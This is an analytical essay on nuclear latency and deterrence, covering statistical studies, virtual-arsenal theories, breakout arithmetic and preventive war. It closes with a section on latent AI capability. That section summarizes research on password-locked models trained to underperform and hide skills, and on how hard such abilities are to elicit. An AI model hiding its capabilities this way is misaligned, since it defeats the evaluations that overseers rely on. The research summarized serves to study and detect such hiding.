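One study found that latency reduced the chance of a dispute by nearly 40%, with other factors held at their averages. The effect was statistically significant, and remained so after accounting separately for countries with active bomb programs. However, disputes between any given pair of countries are rare. If the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, latency would lower it to about 0.6 in 1,000.

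Fuhrmann and Tkach also found that latent states were 77% more likely to start disputes. But this result was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for active bomb programs, so the programs may have been responsible rather than the plants. They call their findings "far from definitive" and say the correlation may not be causal.

Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They also measured latency by enrichment and reprocessing plants, but they tested several military and bargaining outcomes and looked at violent disputes. Latent states were no less likely than other states to be targets of violent disputes and no better at forcing concessions from opponents. They also started more disputes and were more likely to face American economic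 sanctions.

The finding on sanctions is plausible, given how the United States treated South Korea and Taiwan. It may understate the pressure, if Miller is right that many governments give in to threats alone. But the United States may also impose sanctions because a country is hostile or has a weapons program, in which case the finding overstates the effect of latency. Mehta and Whitlark predicted that latency was more likely to harm Iran's economy and security than to help them. Their prediction has held up well, although it concerned an Iran that was complying with the 2015 deal.

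### Why the studies disagree

One likely reason is that Fuhrmann and Tkach's method overstates how much evidence there is. Japan appears as a possible target of more than a hundred other countries each year, with the same latency score every time. Fuhrmann and Tkach allowed for repeated observations of the same pair but not for all these pairs sharing one target, so their test in effect counts Japan's experience with China and its experience with Peru as separate evidence about latency.

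Other political scientists analyzed one observation per country per year from 1945 to 2004, and accounted for repeated observations of the same country. They found that latency had no significant effect on a country's chance of being a target. Latency was still associated with starting more disputes, whether or not the country's leader was inclined to use force. Further work traced that link to dictatorships in which no party or army leadership can restrain the ruler.

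A statistically insignificant result does not show that latency has no effect. With only about thirty latent countries, the margin of error is wide, and a real reduction of 40% could easily go undetected. Mehta and Whitlark therefore offer stronger evidence that latency does not reliably deter than that it never deters.

The two studies also count different events. Fuhrmann and Tkach included threats and shows of force that hurt nobody, while Mehta and Whitlark tested violent disputes. Latency could discourage a rival from sending ships as a threat without discouraging it from bombing an enrichment plant.

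Both groups score latency as present or absent, although its effect may depend on the level. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a state can extract the most from Washington with a middle level of latency. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, used records of events between governments to study American offers of cooperation. Countries with openly declared laboratory-scale plants received more of these offers, while countries that tried to keep laboratory or pilot plants secret received fewer. If open and secret plants have opposite effects, a study that combines them can find almost no average effect, and its result will depend on how many countries of each kind it includes.

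### Fuhrmann's results for restrained and unrestrained programs

In 2024, Fuhrmann made a different comparison, between latent states that are racing for a bomb and those that are not. He calls the second group restrained, so a hedging state can count as restrained.

To estimate the effect on a rivalry, he uses a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = change in pairs where one state becomes latent − change in comparable pairs where neither does

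Suppose two rivals' votes at the United Nations became 15 points more alike after one of them opened an enrichment plant, while comparable rivals' votes became 5 points more alike. The estimated effect of latency would be the difference, 10 points. This is a better test than comparing the Netherlands with every other country, because it compares rivals with rivals and removes differences between the pairs that do not change over time.

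Fuhrmann (2024) used such votes to measure foreign-policy alignment for pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010. The book's statistical chapter, *Reaping Rewards*, also tests fatal military disputes, international crises and American troop deployments. The table gives the results as Fuhrmann described them in his lecture.

| Outcome | Restrained latent state | State racing for a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Military disputes | More reliable deterrence than for a state racing for a bomb | Far less reliable deterrence |
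| International crises | Fewer | Far less reliable deterrence |
| Alignment with a rival | 8–12% closer for at least six years | 10–32% further apart |
| American troops on an ally's soil | More, after a short delay | No result given |
| Preventive attacks on nuclear plants | No added risk reported | Significant risk |
| Arms races | Rivals less likely to build nuclear weapons | Arms racing |

Only the alignment results include effect sizes, and the ranges given for them are not margins of error. Alignment is also the outcome least directly related to war, since two governments can vote together more often and still prepare to fight. The results for crises and attacks matter more for judging whether latent states can coexist safely, but they show only the direction of the effect.

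Fuhrmann thinks the United States sends more troops to reassure an ally that is getting closer to a bomb, but a growing threat from a neighbour could instead have led both the ally to build the plants and the United States to send the troops. The order was different in South Korea, where Park Chung-hee began his weapons program when the United States withdrew troops.

The arms-race result fits a long-standing official worry. In a passage quoted by War on the Rocks, American intelligence concluded in 1981 that the emergence of latent states "could initiate a process of destabilizing counter-actions". Fuhrmann finds that states react this way when a rival appears to be racing for a bomb, and that a state can discourage its rival from building one by showing restraint. On this account, reassurance matters at least as much as the technology, which is consistent with the history of Argentina and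 Brazil.

The two countries had settled their main dispute before either showed the other its enrichment plants, and better relations made it easier for each to hold back. A statistician who saw latency, restraint and closer alignment in the same years might therefore credit latency with an improvement that was already under way. Fuhrmann's method controls for fixed differences between pairs of rivals, but it cannot fully control for changes in their relationship that also affect whether they show restraint.

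Even so, the distinction helps to reconcile the earlier studies. If latency helps restrained states and endangers those racing to build a bomb, its average effect across both groups can be positive, negative or close to zero. In 2015, Fuhrmann and Tkach controlled for active bomb programs but did not test whether latency had a different effect in countries that had one.

### When states attack nuclear programs

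Attacks on nuclear plants are relatively rare, Matthew Fuhrmann observes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. To have enough cases for a statistical test, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out from 1941 to 2000 in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). For example, the United States considered attacking China's program in the early 1960s, and India considered attacking Pakistan's in the 1980s. Some of the actual attacks were part of a larger war, such as Iraq's bombing of the unfinished Iranian reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s.

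Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a country was more likely to attack another's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, if the two had already fought each other, if the country with the program was highly autocratic, or if their foreign-policy interests diverged sharply. They argue that governments will accept serious consequences to stop another country from getting a bomb if they consider it a grave threat. These conditions fit Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria, and help explain why no country attacks nuclear facilities in Japan or the Netherlands.

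The studies are less useful for predicting when an attack will come, because hostile relations and autocratic government often last for decades. Both did in the case of Israel and Iran before 2025. Models that group planned attacks with actual ones, such as the bombing of Osirak, also cannot explain why India and the United States considered attacking but decided against it.

These attacks also do not fit the data on latency very well. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor at Al Kibar in 2007, but Syria had no known reprocessing plant, so a measure based on plants would not classify it as a latent state. A government that fears a rival's bomb has good reason to strike before the rival can make fissile material. Studies that look only at states with enrichment or reprocessing plants therefore miss some of the risk of attack that states face before they become latent.

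### How much so few cases can show

In a statistical analysis, Whitlark and Mehta find that alliances, long rivalries and economic capacity help explain why states seek latency, while energy needs generally do not. Dangerous rivals can hide a deterrent effect of latency, because states that have them would face more disputes even without nuclear plants. Powerful allies can make latency look like a deterrent, because states that have them would probably face fewer disputes anyway. Researchers can adjust for the rivalries and alliances they can measure, but nobody knows which bias remains larger afterwards.

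The small number of countries also limits what a peaceful record can show. Suppose 15 restrained latent states had each gone 30 years without an attack on their nuclear plants, for a total of 450 country-years. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3/450, or one attack in every 150 country-years. That would mean about one attack every ten years among the 15 states. The real uncertainty is greater, because 30 peaceful years in one country are not 30 independent tests.

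Successful deterrence is also largely missing from the data. If a government thought about threatening a latent state and dropped the idea, the researcher records zero disputes, the same as for two countries that never had any reason to fight. Fuhrmann and Kreps recover some of these decisions by counting attacks that governments considered, but they depend on memoirs and archives, which are much fuller for some countries than for others.

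All these data end before the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. Fuhrmann and Tkach's dispute data stop in 2000, Fuhrmann's data on rivals in 2010 and the list of plants in 2012. The attacks would add a prominent case of a latent state that failed to deter, but whether they fit Fuhrmann's theory depends on how he classified Iran. American intelligence agencies said Iran was not building a bomb, which would make it restrained and count against the theory. Israel's government believed Iran was trying to build one, which would make the attacks consistent with the theory.

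Fuhrmann acknowledges that his theory concerns what rivals believe about a nuclear program, while his data record what the latent state was doing. Beliefs differ even within one government, and he points out that some Israeli officials have read Iran's intentions differently from Benjamin Netanyahu. For this reason, his book treats the statistics as secondary to case histories. Iran would be a fair test of the theory only if researchers classified its program using evidence from before the June 2025 attack, without treating the attack itself as proof that Iran had failed to show restraint.

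## Theories of deterrence without assembled weapons

If latency does discourage attacks, as some of the statistics suggest, governments must have some reason to fear a weapon that nobody has built. Most of the theory comes from disarmament debates about whether the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could replace the weapons altogether. Fuhrmann asks the more modest question of whether a latent state gains any protection while other countries keep their arsenals. An argument that settles one of these questions may not settle the other.

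### The ability to rebuild as a substitute for weapons

In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, Jonathan Schell, an American writer who campaigned for disarmament, proposed a treaty under which the nuclear powers would dismantle their weapons but stay ready, to an agreed degree, to make new ones. A government that broke the treaty would expect its rivals to rearm too, and so would expect no lasting advantage. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, quotes Schell's summary: "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". Earlier plans had needed someone to stop a country that cheated, which seemed to require a world government, whereas Schell wanted to rely on nuclear deterrence.

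Schell based his plan for abolition on the fact that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, which opponents of abolition often treat as a fatal objection. With no warheads ready to fire, a false alarm or a misjudgement could not start a nuclear war within minutes. He also wanted countries to keep missile defences, so that a country that cheated with a small, untested force would face defences that its rivals had built openly and tested fully.

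A hostile 1984 review in The New York Review of Books reduced the message of Schell's *The Abolition* to "agree to agree". A reader complained in a letter to the magazine that the reviewer had ignored Schell's central argument, that weapons can deter without existing. The reader was right, because Schell does explain what would hold the treaty together, whether or not it would work. McFarlane (1984), reviewing the book from the peace movement, objected that the plan continued the policy of deterrence. Schell hoped to go further eventually, and according to The New Republic, he saw the abolition of nuclear weapons as a step towards abolishing national sovereignty.

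After the Cold War, the defence analyst Michael Mazarr took up the idea in an article, *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995), and in a book he edited two years later. In his version, countries would take the warheads off their missiles and partly dismantle their weapons, but keep the parts. They could then reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Schell's factories might need months, and this difference matters a great deal.

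The United States already uses a limited form of the idea. Several administrations have argued that the country could safely keep fewer spare warheads in storage if its factories could produce new ones promptly. Ford, who presented this policy for the Bush administration in 2007, regards it as sound. But the policy tests the idea much less severely than Schell's plan would, because the United States still has many weapons ready to fire while its factories build more.

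### Fuhrmann's obstacles and conditions

Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways a state without nuclear weapons might use its ability to build them as a deterrent. It can threaten to build a bomb (deterrence by proliferation), threaten to build one and then use it (deterrence by delayed attack), or leave opponents unsure whether it already has one (deterrence by doubt).

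Deterrence by proliferation is the threat to build nuclear weapons if another state does something unwelcome. If it works, it works because other governments dislike the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1961 President Nasser said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Allies can also make this threat to their protector. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, Fuhrmann (2025) recounts that in 1973 Spain showed Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, a study concluding that it could build a bomb quickly. Spain was implying that the United States should do more to protect it.

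Deterrence by doubt has a less encouraging record. Before the 1991 ground war against Iraq, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device, but the coalition attacked anyway in February. Iraq did not have one, although it had begun a crash program and hoped to have a weapon by April.

All three methods face obstacles, and the most serious is delay. An attacker may not foresee that its victim could build a bomb during the war. If it does, it may expect to win first or to destroy the plants. Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in 1939 in little more than a month, faster than any non-nuclear state could build a bomb today. Even an attacker that expects its victim to have a bomb eventually may not care much, especially if its current leader will have left office by then.

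A second obstacle is that carrying out the threat would hurt the latent state itself. It would have to pay for the weapons and would probably face sanctions, so an opponent may think the state is bluffing. It can also carry out the threat only once, because after building a bomb it can no longer offer to refrain. The remaining obstacle is that the plants may provoke the attack, or the rival bomb program, they were supposed to prevent.

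Fuhrmann argues that three conditions make deterrence without assembled weapons more likely to succeed. One is that the state has an enrichment or reprocessing plant that its opponents know about. The plant shortens the time needed to build a bomb and makes other governments more aware that the state could build one. Argentina and Belgium could probably have built a bomb about equally fast in the early 1980s, but only Argentina was then working on producing bomb material. Foreign governments worried about an Argentine bomb and gave little thought to a Belgian one.

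The stakes must also be high. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody could have believed that Japan would build a bomb in response. That response would be more believable if Japan were invaded.

Finally, the state should reassure others that it will not build a bomb if they leave it alone. This is essential for deterrence by proliferation, because a threat to build a bomb does not deter anyone who expects the state to build it anyway. Reassurance matters less for the other two methods, and it weakens deterrence by doubt, because a state that convincingly shows it has no bomb removes the doubt.

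Events in Iran soon tested part of this theory. In April 2025 Fuhrmann wrote that Iran could still deter an attack if it convinced its opponents that its program would survive one. He thought this might be easier than it seemed, because Iran could move and hide centrifuges and uranium. Israel attacked two months later. The uranium probably survived, but the prospect that it would had not deterred the attackers. Fuhrmann had also warned that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build a bomb, so by his own account one of the three conditions was missing.

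In August 2026, Fuhrmann reviewed his argument in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* and kept all three conditions. He still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed to deter attack without assembled weapons, because they can make bomb material and few people suspect them of having a weapons program. But NATO also protects Germany and the Netherlands, so a long peace there would be little evidence that latency deters. Japan's position depends partly on American policy. Fuhrmann pointed out in 2025 that Trump had previously endorsed a Japanese bomb. If that became American policy, Japan could no longer use the threat of building one to get more American protection.

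### Volpe's middle level of capability

Tristan Volpe's book *Leveraging Latency* (2023) develops his argument that a state has the most bargaining power when it has a middling level of nuclear capability. To win a concession, the state has to convince its opponent both that it will build a bomb if the opponent refuses and that it will stop if the opponent agrees. The threat is hard to believe when the state has little capability, and the promise is hard to believe when it has a great deal.

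Suppose, purely as an illustration, that capability runs from 0 to 1, and that the threat is believable with probability x and the promise with probability 1 − x. Bargaining leverage might then be

x × (1 − x)

At x = 0.1 this is 0.09, at 0.5 it is 0.25, and at 0.9 it is 0.09. If inspectors make the promise more believable at high levels of capability, the peak moves above x = 0.5.

Fuhrmann thinks a state deters better the closer it is to a bomb, provided it can still reassure others, which it can do by accepting inspections and avoiding work on warheads. Volpe doubts that a state can reassure others convincingly enough once it has made bomb material. Japan is a good example of Fuhrmann's argument, and Iran in 2025 is a good example of Volpe's.

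Part of their disagreement comes from differences in what the state wants. A government that wants a concession usually has to offer to give something up, and the more advanced its program, the more it has to surrender to prove that it has stopped. A government that only wants to avoid attack can keep its plants but has to show that it is not using them to build a bomb. High capability could therefore help a state defend itself even if it makes bargaining harder.

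### The race to rearm

The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling made the best-known case against relying on the ability to rebuild weapons. In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962), he argued that countries without advanced weapons could still have a reason to strike first. If a government expected its opponent to rearm, it might start a war before the opponent was ready, using whatever forces it had.

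Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, returned to the problem after four former American officials, including Kissinger, began campaigning for abolition. He compared asking what it means to "have" the bomb with asking whether Switzerland has an army. It does not really have one, he said, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. For nuclear weapons, the useful answer is a schedule of how many a government could produce and how soon, which disarmament would change but could not eliminate. The United States took about five years to build its first two, but a country that has built them before might need only a few weeks.

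Schelling concluded that, without assembled weapons, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, any war could become a nuclear war". In a serious crisis, every government would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild their nuclear weapons, so each would start rebuilding, openly or in secret, and regard this as self-defence. The first to succeed could bomb its rival's nuclear plants, or demand that the rival let in foreign teams to dismantle them.

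He suggested, without much confidence, that the rivals could agree to rearm together, each building a small arsenal under the supervision of the inspectors who had verified disarmament. Both would then have weapons at about the same time, so neither would need to attack to avoid falling behind. But the agreement would have to survive the kind of crisis that had made them want to rearm.

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz disagreed with Schell's image of factories deterring factories. Ford quotes his reply that "only the products of factories can serve as instruments of deterrence". Waltz also worried about a quick, limited attack. If a country seized Hamburg before its opponents had rebuilt their weapons, they would later have to threaten nuclear war to get one city back, and the attacker might not believe them. He expected governments to fear constantly that others could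 rebuild faster, so they might stop racing to build weapons and start racing to shorten the time needed to build them.

The political scientist Charles Glaser, whom Schelling cites as one of the few to question abolition openly, argues in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998) that if relations between the great powers became good enough for disarmament to last, keeping their nuclear weapons would pose little danger. If relations were bad, disarmament could lead to a dangerous race to rearm. This is a strong objection to abolition but a weaker one to latency in states that have never had nuclear weapons, because they have nothing to dismantle.

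Schelling's scenario also depends on how much a government could achieve with its first few bombs. Bollfrass (2009) replies directly to Schelling in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, and traces much of Schelling's case to the assumption that nuclear weapons have almost limitless power and would therefore be irresistible in a major crisis. A government with two untested bombs might reasonably doubt that they would force a large country to surrender. The government would doubt this less if the bombs could destroy the only plants where that country could build its own.

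### The arithmetic of a head start

A simple example shows what rebuilding time can and cannot do. Suppose countries A and B each need T months to build a first weapon. A begins in secret. B notices after D months and starts at once. A has a weapon at month T and B has one at month D + T, so A's monopoly lasts

(D + T) − T = D months

T cancels out. Making weapons slower to rebuild delays both countries equally and leaves the length of the monopoly unchanged.

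But T does affect the response window, the time between discovering the breakout and A's first weapon:

Response window = T − D months

During those months, B or other governments could try sanctions, mediation or an attack with conventional weapons. If B notices after two months and T is 12, they have ten months. If T is 1, A has had a weapon for a month before anyone notices. A's monopoly lasts two months in both cases. (If A announced its weapon immediately, B would start earlier and the monopoly would last only one month, but A might prefer to attack without warning.)

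If the countries rebuild at different speeds, A's monopoly lasts D + TB − TA months, where TA and TB are the number of months A and B need to rebuild.

| Who breaks out first | A's first weapon | B's first weapon | A's monopoly | Response window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A; both need 12 months | Month 12 | Month 14 | 2 months | 10 months |
| A; both need 1 month | Month 1 | Month 3 | 2 months | None |
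| A; A needs 6 months and B needs 12 | Month 6 | Month 14 | 8 months | 4 months |
| A; A needs 12 months and B needs 6 | Month 12 | Month 8 | None; B leads by 4 months | 10 months |

A slow country has little reason to break out against a fast one, because its rival would overtake it. A fast country has much more reason, because its monopoly lasts longer by the full difference between their breakout times. The stronger of the two countries' incentives to break out is therefore weakest when their speeds are equal. Faster detection helps even more. If B noticed A's breakout after one month instead of two, A's monopoly would be a month shorter and the response window a month longer.

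B's leaders might also hesitate, and three months of hesitation would lengthen A's monopoly from two months to five. Ford cites the former weapons inspector David Kay, who observed that governments sometimes avoid finding violations because they do not want to face the consequences. Between the world wars, Allied inspectors ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles. Peter Wilson, a defence analyst, wondered what American president would restart weapons production if that might set off rearmament around the world.

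If A had secretly kept a bomb from before the treaty and suddenly revealed it, B would need T months to build its own. A's monopoly would last a year if T were 12, but a month if T were 1. A long rebuilding time is therefore an advantage against a breakout that starts from nothing but a disadvantage against a secret stock. Mazarr's proposal to rebuild within days or weeks would limit the damage from a secret stock but leave almost no time to stop a breakout.

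Ford also discusses the strategist Herman Kahn, who used the danger of secret stocks to argue for keeping fairly large arsenals. Ten hidden warheads would add only 1% to an arsenal of 1,000, but they would give their owner a monopoly if no one else had any.

These figures hold only if B can keep working after A has its first weapon. If A uses that weapon to destroy B's plants, A's monopoly could last much longer than D months. The case for deterrence without weapons therefore depends heavily on protecting the plants.

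### Protected plants, equal starts and inspection

The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz argue that countries could put the equipment for rebuilding in deep tunnels at several sites. Ford replies that they would also have to protect their bomb material, delivery systems, communications and the routes between them. An attacker has to find a submarine to stop its missiles, but it might stop a dismantled missile by hitting the warhead store, the missile or the road connecting them. Schelling calls this a perverse kind of dispersal.

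Suppose a country needs four different facilities to rebuild, and each has an independent 90% chance of surviving an attack. The chance that all four survive is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the country has two of each and needs only one, the chance that at least one of a given pair survives is 99%, and the chance that the country can still rebuild rises to about 96%. Dispersal helps when it duplicates the whole process, but spreading a single process across more sites makes it easier to stop.

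Mazarr responds to the danger of a first strike by arguing that governments are unlikely to adopt a doctrine of launching weapons as soon as they have reassembled them. Ford rightly finds this unconvincing, because a doctrine written in peacetime would not bind a government that was losing a war. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, argued that the first few rebuilt weapons might steady a crisis if the other side could not destroy them. This sounds to Ford like an argument for keeping ready weapons in the first place. Blair's supporters could answer that dismantling weapons reduces the risk of an accident in the years without a crisis.

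The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 was based on giving rivals equal starting points. The table shows that this reasoning was sound, but equality would be hard to achieve. *Nuclear Weapons Production Complexes in a Disarmed World* (2023) explains that every nuclear-armed country has developed its weapons industry largely in secret, with its own methods and arrangement of plants. Some keep civilian and military work separate, while in others the two overlap. Closing the same type of plant everywhere could therefore delay rearmament by years in one country and by months in another.

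Countries could not close all the plants at once either, because they would need some of them to take weapons apart and store the material safely. *Nuclear Weapons Production Complexes in a Disarmed World* recommends treating disarmament as reversible to a degree that depends on which plants remain and what limits apply to them. In the example, a treaty could lengthen T but not make it infinite.

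Two countries that could rebuild their arsenals equally fast would still each be vulnerable to a coalition. If a third country could rebuild at the same speed and sided with one of them, the other would face two new arsenals with one of its own. The analyst Brad Roberts feared that as more countries prepared to rebuild, others would feel obliged to do the same, and that a single breakout could then quickly set off others.

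Inspection can shorten the time before others notice a breakout, and large production plants would be the easiest things to watch. A small stock of plutonium would be much harder to find. Schelling said that enough for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and he thought only a whistle-blower was likely to expose it. He expected a responsible government to hide some, if only because it would assume that other responsible governments were doing the same. Inspection therefore works well against a breakout that needs new material but poorly against one that uses an old, hidden stock.

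### Why a coming shift in power can cause war

A government may attack a weaker rival because it expects that rival to grow stronger. The rival could promise never to exploit its future strength, but it would have little reason to keep the promise once it had grown stronger. The two might therefore fight even though both would prefer a lasting peaceful settlement.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro analyse this problem in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Let L be what a government expects to lose if its rival gets a bomb, and C the cost of attacking to prevent it. Attacking is worthwhile only if

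L > C

If the government can see everything its rival does, this condition may keep the peace. The rival knows that starting a bomb program would bring an attack, so it does not start one, and the government has no reason to attack. War becomes more likely when the government cannot tell whether the rival has started. A simplified version of the choice is to attack if

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the rival is building a bomb and q is the chance that an attack would stop it.

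Suppose L is 30 and C is 20. If an attack is certain to work, the government attacks when it thinks the chance of a bomb program is above two-thirds. It may therefore attack a country that has no program, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. If an attack has only an even chance of working, it is not worthwhile even when the government is certain the program exists, because 0.5 × 30 is less than 20. This is the best argument for protecting and dispersing plants. But if the rival loses its air defences and C falls to 5, an attack with the same even chance becomes worthwhile once the government thinks the chance of a program is above one-third.

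Iran fits the last case fairly well. Israel's earlier strikes on Iran's air defences had made a larger attack less risky, and Iran's growing stock of 60% uranium made a bomb program easier to suspect. A short breakout time made the problem worse because Israel could not count on detecting a breakout in time to stop it. When there is almost no time to respond, a government has to decide whether to attack at a point when its rival has not yet done anything decisive.

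In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model how a government decides over time whether to attack a rival that is trying to build a bomb. The government has imperfect information about the rival's progress. While a bomb seems far away, the government does better to wait, since the program may fail without an attack. War becomes more attractive when the government thinks the rival is close to succeeding.

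A state that stays just short of a bomb may remain in danger of attack indefinitely, because it never gains the deterrent that building one would provide. Its rival has to keep trusting its intentions, and a single alarming report could start a war. But nearness to a bomb cannot fully explain the attack on Iran, whose breakout time had already been very short for about three years. Japan has been near a bomb for much longer, and its neighbours have probably been restrained both by their estimate of its intentions and by the prospect of fighting the United States.

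### When inspection reveals too much

If uncertainty causes some preventive wars, better inspection ought to help. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why governments often refuse it in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is keeping an agreement may also learn where its weapons are and how to attack them. Let R be the least access that would reassure the rival, and S the most that the inspected country can allow without endangering itself. An agreement is possible only if

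R ≤ S

Coe and Vaynman find this difficulty in the inspections of Iraq after the Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. The same difficulty also fits Iran's complaint that inspections help its enemies choose targets. The less inspectors see of Iran's uranium, the more access the United States and Israel will want before they feel reassured, but the attacks have made Iran less willing to allow it.

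Countries can sometimes narrow the gap, as Brazil did when it hid its centrifuges from inspectors but let them check the uranium. Burying a plant can also make inspection safer for its owner, since revealing the location does less harm if bombs cannot reach the plant. A country that buries a plant and also excludes inspectors gets more protection, but gives its rivals another reason for suspicion.

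Two of the replies to Schelling conflict for the same reason. A capacity to rebuild is safest from attack if its location is secret, but inspectors need to know the location to be sure that nobody is using it. Schelling noted that a country could not open its warhead stores to inspection and still hide them from an enemy. Former nuclear powers would also have to keep weapon designs from inspectors, partly because the NPT forbids them to help other countries build a bomb. Some of the plants would therefore have to be known, inspected and still hard to destroy, which is technically possible for a rich country but expensive.

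### Where supporters and critics part

Schell and Schelling largely agree about what stability would require. No country should be able to destroy another's ability to rebuild, and none should be able to rebuild much faster than its rivals. Every country should notice a breakout early enough to respond. In 1962 Schelling wrote that disarmament should be designed so that falling behind in a new arms race would not be too damaging, and so that governments would not have to rush their response to doubtful evidence. Countries that held back would also need to believe that others would leave them alone, which is Fuhrmann's condition of reassurance.

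Schell and Quinlan disagree about whether governments would behave sensibly when these conditions were only partly met. Schell thought that leaders would learn to look a few steps further ahead and see that aggression leads inevitably to annihilation. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official quoted in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, thought it imprudent to count on everyone having such foresight. Quinlan's view is safer for planning, since a single reckless government with a head start could defeat the arrangement.

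Schelling and Schell also disagreed about how dangerous the present was. Schelling pointed out in 2009 that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for more than 63 years, and he did not want to trade that record for an untested arrangement. Schell feared that a world of ready arsenals would eventually end in catastrophe. The record cannot show who was right, because even if the chance of nuclear war were one in 200 every year, the probability of 63 years without one would be about 73%.

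Schell's plan also assumes that countries want nuclear weapons mainly to deter other nuclear weapons. Ford points out that a country facing a much stronger conventional army might welcome a return to nuclear arsenals on both sides, so the prospect of its rival rearming would not deter it. Such a country would accept disarmament only if something else, such as an alliance or a limit on conventional forces, protected it from invasion.

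Despite these objections, latency may still be useful to a country such as Japan. Waltz is surely right that an existing bomb deters better than the ability to build one, but a weaker deterrent may still discourage some attacks. Fuhrmann could be right about latent states in a world where other states have nuclear weapons, even if most of what Waltz says about a disarmed world is true.

India and Pakistan are the closest historical case of rivals relying on weapons they could quickly assemble. In 1993 James Woolsey, the American director of central intelligence, said that both could assemble the components within a very short time. They avoided a major war in the following years, which is some evidence for Mazarr's idea. But both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which suggests that neither was content with an undeclared capability. Pakistan then started a limited war at Kargil in 1999,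 so open possession did not prevent all fighting between them.

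## Latent AI capability and how fast it could become dangerous

An actor has latent AI capability if it could quickly produce or release a dangerous AI system but has not done so. The actor may have the chips and staff to train such a system. It may already have trained one and be keeping it behind safeguards or limited access. Or it may be running a model with a dangerous ability that no test has yet revealed. An AI breakout means breaking an agreed or self-imposed limit on AI development to reach a prohibited level. How long that takes depends heavily on where the actor starts.

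### Chips, withheld models and undiscovered abilities

Chips and staff are the closest counterpart to an enrichment plant. Developers train models in large data centers and measure the work in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that the chips perform. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that the American government could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 if it pooled private companies' chips and spent about the same share of national income as at the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. That is 20,000 times the 10²⁵ operations above which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra requirements on models. The estimate assumes that money and political support are available and deals mainly with physical limits such as electricity.

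A data center that serves ordinary customers can also train a dangerous model, much as centrifuges that make reactor fuel can make bomb material. But AI has no equivalent of the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA uses as its measure of how much might be enough for a bomb. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and the amount needed for any given ability falls as training methods improve.

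A trained model that its developer withholds is more like a bomb in storage than the ability to build one. Several developers were in this position in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted its most powerful features for cyberattack and defence, and it shelved the planned release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In all these cases, the slow and expensive work was done. The developer could release the full capability whenever it chose, and a thief could obtain it by copying the model's files. A developer can also keep using a model internally while withholding it from the public.

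A developer can run an AI model for months without knowing everything it can do. This has no clear nuclear counterpart, because the owner of highly enriched uranium knows what the material can do. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques such as better prompts, access to software tools, and programs that break a task into steps. Most of these techniques improved a model's test results as much as using five times the training computation would have, and some as much as using twenty times. Any further training the techniques required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

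In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested how well developers can find hidden abilities in AI models. They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. A few good worked examples were often enough. The method was less reliable without good examples, which developers would probably lack when a model can do something that no human can demonstrate.

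A government could therefore have a dangerous ability within reach without having decided to hedge, and inspectors who counted its chips would not detect that ability. Once somebody published a technique for drawing it out, everyone with a copy of the model could use the technique the same day.

### How many actors are close

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest country. If an American company withholds a model because it has a dangerous new ability, a Chinese developer might have a comparable model about seven months later. The estimate is for general performance, and the lag in a specific skill, such as finding software flaws, could be longer or shorter. It also reflects conditions in which American developers keep advancing and Chinese developers learn from them, so it does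 not show how quickly China would catch up if American developers stopped.

Few countries could train a leading model on their own. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that the United States and China could together control the supply of new AI chips, because only a few companies design the chips and only a few factories make them. But more developers are passing regulators' thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. One company may train several of these models, so there may be fewer developers than models. The threshold is also no longer close to the frontier, so a model above it is not necessarily dangerous.

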